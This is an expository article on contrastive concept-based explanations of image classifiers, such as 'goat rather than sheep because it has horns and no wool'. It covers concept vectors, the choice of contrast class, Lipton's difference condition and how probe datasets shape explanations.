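# Contrastive Explanations of Image Classifiers Using Concepts That Are Present or Absent

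## What a contrastive concept explanation says

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goat", from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical settings learned from labelled photographs, and nobody can tell from those settings why a particular picture got its label. The field of explainable AI tries to supply the reason afterwards. A contrastive concept explanation does this by comparing the label the classifier gave with another it could have given, using visual properties that have everyday names.

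*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives this example: the picture is a goat and not a sheep because it has horns and a beard and has no wool. "Goat" is the predicted class, the label that needs explaining, and "sheep" is the alternative class, which the reader might have expected instead. A concept, in this literature, is a visual property that people can name. Horns and beard are concepts present in the picture, and wool is a concept absent from it. The explanation treats each concept as binary, either present or absent.

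The sentence implies that adding wool to the picture and removing the horns and beard should change the classifier's answer from goat to sheep. Some pairs of classes need only one change. In the same paper, adding stripes changes the answer from dog to thylacine (an extinct striped marsupial), and removing bumps changes it from toad to frog. Akula and colleagues concede that other features of goats and sheep may also have influenced the label, but the sentence includes only the few that matter most.

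Such a sentence can be wrong in two ways. The goat may have no beard, which anyone can see from the picture. Or the goat may have a beard, but the model relied on the rocky hillside in the background instead, which no one can tell from the picture alone. Faithfulness is the usual term for how far an explanation describes what the model really used, and a sentence can read very well without being faithful at all.

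### From pixels to a margin

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, normally three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer before the last computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from its input. The last layer turns the final list of activations into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. A classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard photograph collection with 1,000 classes, produces 1,000 logits for every picture.

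Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, write this as two functions in a row. The first, $g$, takes the image $x$ to its activations $a(x)$. The second, $h$, takes those activations to the logits $z$. For a comparison between two classes the quantity of interest is the margin:

$$M(x) = z_{\text{goat}}(x) - z_{\text{sheep}}(x)$$

Suppose the goat logit is 9.1 and the sheep logit is 7.4, so the margin is 1.7. Classifiers usually convert logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The ratio of the goat probability to the sheep probability is then $e^{1.7}$, about 5.5, whatever the other 998 logits are. This makes the margin suitable for a question about two classes. Such a question leaves out evidence that supports both classes equally. If hooves raise the goat and sheep logits by the same large amount, the margin doesn't change.

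The activations are not labelled with concepts such as "horns", so researchers represent a concept with a concept vector, a direction in the space of activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the usual method for finding one in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst collects pictures that show the concept, say striped objects, and a second set of random pictures, then records the network's activations for both sets at one chosen layer. A linear classifier learns a flat boundary that separates the two groups of activations. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the side where the striped pictures lie. To test whether making a picture "more striped" makes the network more likely to classify it as a zebra, the analyst moves the picture's activations a small step in this direction and checks whether the zebra logit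 rises.

The method needs few pictures. Kim and colleagues took 30 per concept from an image search and still showed that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. It can also easily mislead its users, because any set of pictures yields a vector, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times against fresh random pictures, and discarded concepts whose results were inconsistent. Even a stable vector may represent something other than its name. When they sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked closest, presumably because of what the people in the example photographs were wearing.

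With a concept vector, the presence of a concept is also a matter of degree. An image's activations align more or less strongly with the horn direction, and somebody chooses the threshold above which the image counts as having horns.

### The same goat, explained in other ways

The most familiar alternative is the saliency map, a heatmap that marks the pixels with the most effect on the prediction. For the goat, it might highlight the area around the head. The reader still has to work out whether the horns, the beard or the shape of the face caused the highlighting, and whether that region favoured goat over sheep in particular or over all the other classes.

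Kim and colleagues tested how well people do this kind of reading. They trained networks on photographs with captions printed in the image and used a separate test to determine whether each network relied on the photograph or the caption. They then asked 50 online workers to judge this from saliency maps. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment covered two saliency methods and a rather artificial choice, so it is evidence against heatmaps but doesn't show that sentences do better.

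Wool poses a more basic difficulty because the goat has none, so a heatmap has no woolly pixels to highlight. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem on a tiny network that sorts images by whether they contain a green pixel. For the class "no green pixel", a standard saliency method highlighted the pixels of other colours and did not indicate that the absence of green mattered. If the heatmap for "goat" is computed on pictures of other animals, wool would show up as evidence against goat, but the heatmap is then on a different photograph from the one being explained.

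Hesse and colleagues found that image classifiers use the absence of patterns as well as their presence. For each channel (a group of related activations) in the last main layer of ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. A random patch lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16. A patch showing the pattern the channel responded to least lowered it to 0.03, so the channel's strong response depended partly on that pattern being missing. In the cases they inspected by eye, the suppressing patterns often came from closely related classes, such as Border Collies and Leonbergers. This is weaker evidence about the final label than about single channels, but it makes "has no wool" a plausible kind of reason for a network's classification.

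A second alternative is a ranked list of concepts with weights, such as horns 0.8, hooves 0.6, beard 0.5 and grass 0.2. This names the concepts but doesn't compare the classes, so the reader has to know or guess that sheep have hooves too. When two classes look alike, explaining each by itself can fail. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes an attempt to explain "Alaskan Malamute" through typical example images. The classifier gave those images an average probability of 0.14 for malamute, 0.16 for Siberian husky and 0.37 for Eskimo dog, so the explanation had captured a generic sled dog. Choosing the images to separate malamute from husky raised the malamute probability to 0.50.

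Finally, a counterfactual is an altered version of the input that gets a different label, such as the goat photograph edited until the classifier answers "sheep". A related method, in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), looks for the region of the image that made the model predict one class instead of another. People learning to tell bird species apart did better when these explanations were added to their training examples. Pictures can therefore teach a difference, but they leave the viewer to name it. For example, *SCOUT* (2020) marks matching regions on photographs of two albatrosses, and the viewer must notice that the Laysan has a white throat and yellow bill and the Sooty a black throat and black bill. Hesse and colleagues point out that methods that swap content between images are also ambiguous, because putting wool where the beard was both adds something and deletes something,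 and the changed label does not reveal which of the two mattered.

### Contrastive is one property, binary is another

The goat sentence compares two classes and uses yes-or-no concepts. An explanation can easily do one without the other, though discussions of the form tend to treat the two together.

Visser and colleagues produce contrastive explanations that are graded rather than binary. Their method divides the margin between two classes among a set of concepts and gives each concept a signed number, positive if it favours the predicted class and negative if it favours the alternative. They apply it to beagles and English foxhounds, which their classifier often confuses. In this comparison, one concept drawn from beagle pictures counted strongly for foxhound, and another that ranked high for beagle in general did little to separate the two breeds. An ordinary ranked list would have presented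 both as evidence for beagle. The result is a bar chart of ten weights that explains why the classifier chose one breed rather than the other.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents the opposite case. It treats every concept as present or absent and looks for sufficient sets, the fewest concepts that keep the label the same when all the others are erased from the activations. For some ship photographs, "harbour" alone is enough to keep the label. This is useful to know, but it answers "why ship?" without comparing ship to any other class. The paper also computes minimal change sets, the fewest concepts whose erasure changes the label, and calls these contrastive. Its definition accepts any new label, so these sets explain "why ship rather than not-ship?", not the narrower question "why ship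 rather than airplane?"

In *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) learned rules that recognise pain from facial movements in video. One rule classifies an expression as pain when the brows lower, the cheeks rise and the lids tighten. Applied to a particular patient, this rule explains the label in yes-or-no terms, but they note that it doesn't contrast pain with any other expression. They also give an explanation, again in yes-or-no terms, of why an expression is pain rather than disgust, which people easily mistake for pain: the lids are tightened and the nose is not wrinkled.

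The distinction matters most in experiments. If readers do better with the goat sentence than with a heatmap, the cause could be the comparison, the yes-or-no concepts, or simply the use of words. Researchers can't tell which if the experiment changes all three at once.

### Where the form came from

Teaching by small differences is much older than today's image classifiers. Winston (1970), in *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, wrote a program that learned what an arch is from drawings of toy-block arches and almost-arches. It learned that the two uprights must not touch from a drawing in which they did. In a memo from the same period, *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot*, he called these counterexamples "near misses". Concept vectors and pertinent negatives both appeared around the start of 2018. Pertinent negatives are features whose absence a label depends on. Dhurandhar, Chen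 and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, took the term from medicine, where a patient with cough, cold and fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. In their image experiments, the features were pixels of handwritten digits. For example, a 3 is a 3 partly because it lacks a short stroke that would make it a 5. Later that year, *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (2018) and *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) combined named attributes with a named alternative, explaining, for instance, that a cardinal is not a scarlet tanager because it lacks black wings. These systems picked attributes of the other species that matched the picture badly, which shows that the bird lacks black wings but not whether the classifier's label depended on them. From 2020 on, Akula's group combined concept vectors with contrast and searched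 for the concepts whose addition or removal changes the classifier's output.

### The claim about readers, and the steps behind a sentence

Nearly everyone who has proposed this form of explanation has claimed that it is easy to follow. Akula and colleagues call it more natural for both experts and non-experts, and better than heatmaps. The textbook chapter *Human-friendly Explanations* holds that a contrastive explanation is easier to understand than a complete one and advises giving one to three reasons, "even if the world is more complex". Dhurandhar and colleagues considered the objection that reducing features to present or absent discards information. They replied that they believe such explanations are lucid, and that readers who want the exact values can look them up.

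Supporters of the claim accept that it has limits. The same textbook chapter advises against short contrastive explanations for someone who is debugging a model or has a legal duty to list every factor. Contrastive explanations can also be long. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) uses the template "contains these concepts and does not contain those" for teapots and vases, and its median explanation had about 17 concepts even when only the most relevant ones were allowed. An explanation of that length is still binary and contrastive, but few people would find it easy to understand.

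To get from a photograph to a sentence like the one about the goat, and to find out whether it helps anybody, someone has to do the following:

1. Choose the alternative class. "Rather than a sheep" is of little use to a reader who expected an antelope.
2. Choose the vocabulary of concepts, and decide for each one whether the picture contains it.
3. Score how far each concept moves the margin between the two classes.
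4. Find the smallest set of concepts whose switching on or off changes the class.
5. Put the result into words, which includes deciding how many concepts to mention and how to express an absence.
6. Check the sentence against the model, by altering the concepts it names and seeing whether the output changes accordingly.
7. Test it on people. The stricter tests use forward simulation, in which participants study some explanations and then predict the model's output on new images.

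## Why people compare, and choosing the class to compare against

Since the 1980s, several philosophers have argued that "why goat rather than sheep?" is usually easier to answer than "why goat?", even though it mentions one more class. Researchers who build contrastive explanations for classifiers rely heavily on this argument.

The need to compare starts with the number of causes behind any event. In an essay on causal explanation, David Lewis describes a car crash produced jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner, an approaching car, and other causes. A classifier's output has even more causes, because every pixel and every learned parameter can contribute to the goat logit. Anyone explaining the label can mention only a few of these contributions, and needs a rule for choosing them.

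### Lipton's difference condition

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, took the rule from the comparison in the question. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) closely examines one of his later examples, in which Lipton went to the theatre to see *Jumpers* on an evening when *Candide* was also playing. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers* at all, because it gives no reason for going out. A contrastive question therefore takes less to answer than a plain "why" question.

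Under Lipton's difference condition, as Miller (2021) reports it in *Contrastive explanation*, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" has to name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q didn't happen. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton illustrates this with two patients. Smith developed paresis, a late result of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both men had it, it doesn't explain the difference, although it still caused Smith's paresis. The same cause can also explain one comparison but not another. A drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when another country with the same drought did not. The explanation there may be that the Indian government had not stored enough food.

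Each answer names something present in one case and absent from the other, which is already the form of the goat sentence. Miller, a computer scientist, writes the condition in symbols, and this brings the two even closer. Let $P$ be the label "goat" and $Q$ the label "sheep". In slightly simplified form, the explanation needs two features $c$ and $c'$ such that

$$c \text{ causes } P, \quad c' \text{ would cause } Q, \quad c \text{ is present}, \quad c' \text{ is absent}.$$

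Horns can serve as $c$ and wool as $c'$.

The comparison also limits which absences are worth mentioning. The goat has no wool, but it also has no wheels, feathers or handle, and a list of everything missing from a photograph would be endless. Lavelle and Botterill (2013) propose solving this with a small amendment to Lipton's condition in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*. On this approach, the goat's lack of wool matters because sheep have wool, while its lack of wheels would matter only if the alternative were something like a cart.

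Lipton admitted that his condition was too simple, and three of the gaps he listed affect classifiers directly. First, he had no exact account of what makes an absent event the "corresponding" one. An invitation from one university and a missing invitation from another clearly correspond, but horns and wool less clearly do. Second, the condition works best with two actual cases, such as Smith and Jones, whereas one photograph with one label is a single case. Lipton compared such questions to asking why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, and he thought it promising to also ask what would have been different earlier if it had fallen. One can ask this about a classifier by searching for the concepts that would have had to differ for the label to be "sheep". Third, real cases nearly always contain several differences, some of which work against each other, and the condition doesn't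 settle which to cite.

Lipton's account of why people compare an event with a second one is also useful for image classifiers. The question of how a picture would have differed if its label had not been "goat" has no definite answer, since the label could have been anything from "ibex" to "bathtub". Naming "sheep" narrows the question and holds fixed whatever goats and sheep have in common, even if the person asking couldn't list all of it. Lipton's practical example is a car belching black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also keep the engine running, and removing one of those might only stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to lead to the fault.

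### Does a comparison really need less?

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?". A full answer would then have to explain both P and not-Q, so the comparison would save no work. Miller reports Lipton's reply, which uses the example of a burning barn. Explaining both parts would mean giving every cause of the fire, including the oxygen in the air, and then explaining why barns don't normally burn down, which is more than anyone asking the question wants.

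John Carroll disputed the theatre example. He held that a taste for contemporary plays does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*, so the plain question is no harder than the contrastive one. Gijsbers answers with the case of a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and, when asked why, replies that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. This may explain why he chose the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself. Gijsbers seems right, and the example shows that a contrastive explanation can be correct and easy to give, yet leave out what most needed explaining.

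Christopher Hitchcock's proposal is more conciliatory. He treats the comparison as an assumption, so that the question becomes "why *Jumpers*, given that it was either *Jumpers* or *Candide*?" For a classifier this has an exact form. If the label must be either goat or sheep, the probability of goat depends only on the margin $M$:

$$p(\text{goat} \mid \text{goat or sheep}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-M}}$$

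With a margin of 1.7, this is about 0.85. But the classifier may have given goat a probability of only 0.11 and sheep 0.02, with the other 0.87 spread thinly over hundreds of classes. The goat sentence would be the same in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the classifier was very unsure.

Paul Humphreys and others have also denied that every question implies a comparison. Someone can ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it wasn't red. Gijsbers grants this, but argues that such a person is asking for everything that made a difference, which nobody can supply. He concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of a full explanation. On this view, there are 999 fragments for each label a 1,000-class model assigns, one for each alternative. Gijsbers adds that a contrastive explanation isn't necessarily short. If a colleague falls past the office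 window, the reasons he is falling rather than safely indoors include his jumping off the roof, his distrust of doctors, and endless others, so someone still has to select among them.

### What is known about how people explain

The case for contrast in explainable AI usually rests on Miller's (2017) survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes, selected under the influence of known biases, and find causes more satisfying than probabilities. He also found that explaining is social, because the explainer fits the answer to what they think the other person already believes. Mittelstadt,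 Russell and Wachter (2019) reached much the same view of what "why" questions about models require in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, but they followed Miller's review closely, so their paper is not separate evidence.

Some experiments show that people compare without being told to. Chin-Parker and Cantelon (2017) asked people in a category-learning study to explain why an item belonged to its category. The explanations implicitly referred to another category, and this contrast also affected what people learned. In *Background shifts affect explanatory style*, Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010) found that the background to a sequence of events influenced how often people explained it by a mechanism or by a purpose.

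When people explain an event, they pick out only some of its causes, and a common view is that they pick the abnormal ones. In an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, which Miller retells, a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The oxygen and the dry hay were causes too, but most barns have both and don't burn, so the cigarette sets this barn apart from normal ones. Hilton (1991) makes the same point about the atomic bombing of Japan. The war was a necessary condition, but it was equally present in the imagined case where the United States didn't drop the bomb, so it doesn't explain why the bomb was dropped. Cheng and Novick (1991) note that crash investigators don't give gravity as the cause of a plane crash, but they doubted that abnormality accounts for this and ran two experiments testing their own model against versions of that view. For a classifier,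 this means that a reader who asks only "why beagle?" is probably comparing the label with whatever seemed normal or expected to them.

This research supports the claim that people explain by comparing, but it gives much less support to the claim that comparisons are easier to understand. In his later paper, Miller says that contrastive explanations are simpler and less demanding for both the explainer and the listener, but he cites three philosophers (Lewis, Lipton and Petri Ylikoski) and no experiments. Lipton's argument shows that the explainer has less to find out, but whether the listener understands the explanation better is an empirical question.

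### One picture or two

Miller's later paper also separates two kinds of question that people tend to confuse. "Why was this image labelled goat rather than sheep?" is counterfactual, because the image was not labelled sheep. A bi-factual question compares labels that two images actually received, as in "Why was this image labelled goat when that one was labelled sheep?"

The two questions need different answers. To answer the first, an explainer must work out what would have had to differ in the goat photograph. To answer the second, it compares two photographs and cites a difference that affected the labels. If the second animal was a shorn sheep, "has no wool" is true of both pictures and can't explain why their labels differ, although it may be a good answer to the first question. Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on the bi-factual kind, even though people ask for it. In a study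 of an AI diagnosis system for intensive care, some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms, whether or not the diagnosis had been the same.

### How the alternative changes the answer

Lipton's condition takes the contrast class Q as given, but in practice someone has to choose it, and the choice determines which concepts can appear in the explanation. Miller's example is a picture of a crow. Its beak, feathers, wings and feet are good reasons for the label "crow", but they don't answer "why not a magpie?" because magpies have them too, so that answer has to rely mainly on the colouring.

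Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "beagle". Visser and colleagues found that when the alternative is English foxhound, most of the evidence that the animal is a dog supports both classes and largely cancels in the margin. This leaves little to explain the choice, which may be why their model often confuses the two. When the alternative is Rhodesian ridgeback, which the model confuses with beagle less often, more of the concepts clearly favour beagle. If the alternative is a teapot, the explanation can truthfully cite fur, ears, a muzzle, four legs and the absence of a spout. The classifier may well have relied on these, but they would support "foxhound" or "ridgeback" just as well, so the reader learns only that the picture shows a dog. An alternative is too remote if the explanation still works when a closely related class replaces the predicted one.

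A high score from an explanation method does not prevent this. For 12 classes, Visser and colleagues moved the alternative step by step farther away in ImageNet's class hierarchy. Each time, they altered the two concepts that counted most for the pair, then compared the change in the pair's margin with the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else. For beagle and foxhound, the alteration also affected the evidence for dogs in general. As the alternative became more remote, the pair's own margin tended to account for a larger share of the total change. They reasonably take this as a sign that their method reflects the meaning of the classes, but it is not a reason to prefer remote alternatives, because altering the fur concept could change the margin between beagle and teapot a great deal without telling the reader anything new.

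### Taking the alternative from the classifier

The simplest choice is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit. It is the alternative closest to being predicted, and identifying it requires only the classifier's output for that image. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues) shows how this choice can go wrong. A common classifier gave one of the paper's photographs probabilities of 0.839 for cello, 0.081 for acoustic guitar, 0.036 for banjo, 0.021 for violin and 0.008 for electric guitar. The runner-up is acoustic guitar, but the evidence for it comes from a different instrument on the left of the picture. "Why cello rather than guitar?" is then mostly a question about which object to label. The class that competes with cello for the same object is violin, in fourth place.

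An analyst can instead compare against the class that the model most often confuses with the predicted one across many pictures. Visser and colleagues' beagle and foxhound are such a pair. This choice reflects a lasting weakness of the model and doesn't depend on one odd photograph. But it can miss what happened in a particular photograph, because the analyst compares every beagle with a foxhound, even a beagle that the model nearly called a basset.

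A program can choose the comparison class from a class hierarchy, without using the model. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so the program can look up a beagle's nearest relatives and pick one. People usually find the comparison sensible. But WordNet groups things by what they are, and a classifier may confuse things that only look alike. Xie and colleagues describe two photographs of screwdrivers. The classifier GoogleNet scored one 0.49 for screwdriver and 0.38 for syringe, and the other 0.50 for syringe and 0.38 for screwdriver. The two classes are far apart in WordNet, so a rule that picks close relatives would not have compared them.

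Xie and colleagues' method, CWOX, learns the groups of competing classes from the model's behaviour. They run the classifier on its training pictures and record the top few classes for each. They treat each list as a short document whose words are class names, then apply a technique for finding words that tend to occur together. The technique arranges the classes in a tree, where hare and wood rabbit, for example, share a branch. For a new picture, the program takes the top classes, either a fixed number such as five or enough to cover 95% of the probability, and uses the tree to sort them into groups. The musical instruments form two groups, one with the cello and violin and the other with the two guitars and the banjo.

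The explanation then has two stages. It first contrasts the groups, which mainly shows where each object is, and then contrasts the classes within a group. For this purpose a group $C$ has a logit of its own,

$$z_C = \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c},$$

and its probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, here 0.86 for cello and violin and 0.125 for the other three. Within the first group, the large lower body of the instrument favours cello, and the middle of the strings favours violin. Xie and colleagues produce heatmaps, which did better than simpler versions in their tests on people. Nothing in the grouping depends on heatmaps, though, and the group logits could supply a margin for concepts too.

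CWOX seems the best of the automatic choices for pictures with several objects, but it can group classes because their objects appear together in photographs. Computer mouse and keyboard form a group for this reason, and Xie and colleagues treat them as competing labels for one composite object. A yes-or-no sentence such as "mouse rather than keyboard, because there are no keys" would be false of most desks.

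The alternative can also be the class of the most similar picture with a different label. A program can find this picture by searching a collection for the differently labeled image whose activations are closest to those of the beagle photograph. This provides the second actual case that Lipton's condition works best with, and it resembles what the clinicians asked for. The reader can also check the difference by eye, as with Winston's near misses. But two pictures may be close because both show a lawn or the same pose, and then the second picture's label may not interest anyone.

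Xie and colleagues list other choices from earlier work. One is the class predicted by a smaller model, which *SCOUT* used, perhaps because a weaker model's mistakes resemble a beginner's. Another is all the other classes together, but this amounts to asking why the model predicted its class, without any contrast. David-Hillel Ruben, one of Lipton's critics, called "why did it happen rather than not?" a tedious way of saying "why did it happen?"

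### Taking the alternative from the reader

None of these rules uses any information about the person who will read the explanation. Miller points out that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and that the alternative is what they had expected, so the alternative shows what they don't know. The simplest way to find it is to let users name it. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, let its users ask why it hadn't done something else. If a user asks "why isn't this a basset?", basset is the best class to compare against, and statistics on foxhounds can't identify a better one.

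However, some users have no particular expectation or don't know which classes the model has. Akula and colleagues add that someone who wants to understand a model with thousands of classes can't work through every pair. Their system, CX-ToM, tries to pick the pair that will teach the user the most. "ToM" stands for "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for working out what someone else believes. In their example, the model labels a photograph "woman", and the other possible labels are "man" and "deer". A user who trusts the model to recognise people, but doubts that it can tell women from men, gets the comparison with "man". A user who isn't sure that it can recognise a person at all gets the comparison with "deer". A remote alternative is therefore sometimes the right one, and a rule based only on the classifier couldn't choose correctly for both users.

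The system estimates what the user understands about the model and updates that estimate during a dialogue. Akula and colleagues trained the part that selects explanations on a game in which the user sees a blurred photograph and has to say, for example, whether the person in it is running or walking. The program has the sharp photograph and answers questions by unblurring small circles of the user's copy. It learned by trial and error which explanations helped, using 1,000 sports photographs. About 2,400 online workers took part in the experiments. Akula and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simple learning problem and not a rich model of a person's mind. Choosing which part of a picture to reveal is also a different task from choosing which two classes to compare, so success at the game is only indirect evidence that the system picks good pairs.

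A guess about which alternative the reader has in mind can be wrong, and the reader may never notice if the explanation doesn't name the alternative. Gijsbers retells a story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks. Sutton answers, "Because that is where the money is." This explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading an honest life.

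With a classifier, the mix-up can be harder to spot. Suppose a user thinks the dog in a photograph is a basset and asks "why beagle?" The program compares beagle with English foxhound without telling the user, and answers "because it has short legs". This is a sound reason to choose beagle over foxhound, since foxhounds are taller. But bassets have even shorter legs, so the user will take the answer as evidence for basset and conclude that the model is faulty. Adding "rather than an English foxhound" to the answer would prevent this and let the user ask about bassets instead.

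## Choosing the concepts and deciding whether each is present

Before a program can explain that a dog is a beagle rather than a foxhound "because it has short legs", somebody has to add "short legs" to the program's vocabulary, and the program needs a rule for deciding whether the dog in the photograph has them. Both steps come before the program compares the two breeds, so an error in either carries over into the explanation.

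An analyst can use concepts that people have named or extract recurring patterns from the network's activations. Readers will understand the named concepts, but the network may not use anything that corresponds to them. The extracted patterns do come from the network, but someone has to work out what to call them.

### Concepts from labelled pictures

Kim and colleagues start with a word for the concept when they build a concept vector, so the main work is finding and labelling example pictures. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar used 200 pictures with the concept and 200 without for each of 112 bird attributes. Most researchers avoid this work by using a probe dataset, in which people have already labelled the concepts. One of these, Broden, has labels for nearly 1,200 objects, parts, colours, textures and scenes. The vocabulary is then limited to the concepts that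 the dataset's makers chose to label.

A good detector for stripes shows that the activations at one layer contain information about stripes. The layers above may not use that information, so the detector doesn't prove that the classifier uses stripes.

The same datasets can supply names for single neurons, the individual units whose outputs make up the activations. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, checks where in each picture a neuron is active and gives the neuron the label whose marked regions best overlap those places. Neurons are already part of the network's computation, so obtaining them takes no extra work, but their names are less reliable. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that individual neurons often mix several concepts, so any single name for such a neuron is partly wrong.

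### How much depends on the probe dataset

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much concept-based explanations depend on the labelled pictures used to produce them. They used three methods to explain one classifier, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They applied each method twice, once with ADE20k, a probe dataset of about 20,000 pictures, and once with Pascal, which has about 10,000.

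The simplest method predicted the classifier's labels from the concepts marked in each picture. The top concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was important for "cornfield" with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Of 123 neurons labelled with both datasets, 60 received very different names, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the two datasets' concept vectors for each of 32 concepts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was below 0.1, although the vectors detected their concepts reasonably well within their own datasets.

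The classifier was the same throughout, so the differences came from the pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that they arise partly from how often each concept appears. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, but admit that very few probe datasets are available.

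Their second finding is that the concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are used to explain. If a classifier recognises bathrooms by their toilets and showers, they reasoned, toilets and showers should be easier to learn than bathrooms. They trained linear detectors for the concepts on the activations of a standard network and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. Average precision is high when pictures that contain the concept rank above those that don't. The median Broden concept scored 7.6%, against 37.5% for the median scene. For birds the gap was larger, with 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. Among the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes, at least one was always harder to learn than the scene itself, and for "bathroom" all five were.

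Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only easily learned concepts, because explanations that use harder ones can't be correct. That seems slightly too strong. Several weak cues can together identify a scene better than any of them alone, so a network with poor detectors for toilets, showers and bathtubs could still recognize bathrooms well. But a yes-or-no explanation consists of individual statements such as "there is a bathtub", which would often be wrong if the detectors were poor.

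In the third part of the study, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online workers and gave them either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example pictures per class. In the concept groups, each participant marked which concepts were present in a picture, and the web page used the answers to calculate a score for each of four scenes. The participant then guessed which scene the model had predicted. For the concept groups, the table shows the accuracy of choosing the scene with the highest score.

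| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | (no such task) | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, and flawless answers about the concepts would have given 100%, because the study used only pictures for which the correct concepts lead to the model's label. More than a third of the predictions were wrong because people misjudged what was in the picture. People shown example pictures, which need no concepts, predicted nearly as well in less time.

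Participants also chose how many concepts they would like, after seeing how the accuracy of the explanations rose with their length. Of these participants, 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. The paper's often-repeated upper bound of 32 concepts is based on these answers. The bound reflects how many concepts people will tolerate rather than how many they can identify reliably, since even with 8 they missed more than a quarter of those in the picture. The explanations were also weighted sums over four scenes, so the bound is weak evidence of how many concepts belong in a sentence about a goat and a sheep.

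### Vocabularies that need no concept labels

An analyst can type in the concepts instead of using a probe dataset. CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions, turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, and a picture's list resembles the lists for texts that describe it. To use CLIP on a different classifier, the analyst trains a simple linear map from the classifier's activations to CLIP's numbers. Text-To-Concept, which introduced this method, needs ordinary pictures but no concept labels. Often another program writes the concepts. For each image, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, got 100 candidate descriptions from a language model given only the predicted class and 30 from a model also given the image.

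Text prompts are easy to use, but they tend to name what is visible, whether or not it affected the label. For one photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", Text-To-Concept returned "cushions". Yamauchi and colleagues try to correct this by finding the six units that contributed most to the class's logit, generating a picture that strongly activates those units, and looking for the text that best matches this picture. For the cat, the result was "whisker spots".

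This is a better answer, but there is little evidence that it holds in general. The main tests compare each description with the artificial pictures, which gives the new method an advantage because it selects descriptions that match those pictures. Even with this advantage, its average similarity for one classifier was 0.216, compared with 0.209 for Text-To-Concept and 0.207 for descriptions picked at random from the list. Some of the descriptions, such as a snake's "venomous look", are also useless for a yes-or-no sentence because nobody can check whether they are present.

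Another approach is to group the network's activations first and name the groups afterwards. The early method ACE cuts pictures of a class into segments and clusters those with similar activations. ICE instead uses matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations as sums of a few recurring patterns, and CRAFT applies the same idea to square patches of the picture. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues return to segments but get them from the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects and their parts much more cleanly. Their method, HU-MCD, used 400 pictures per class.

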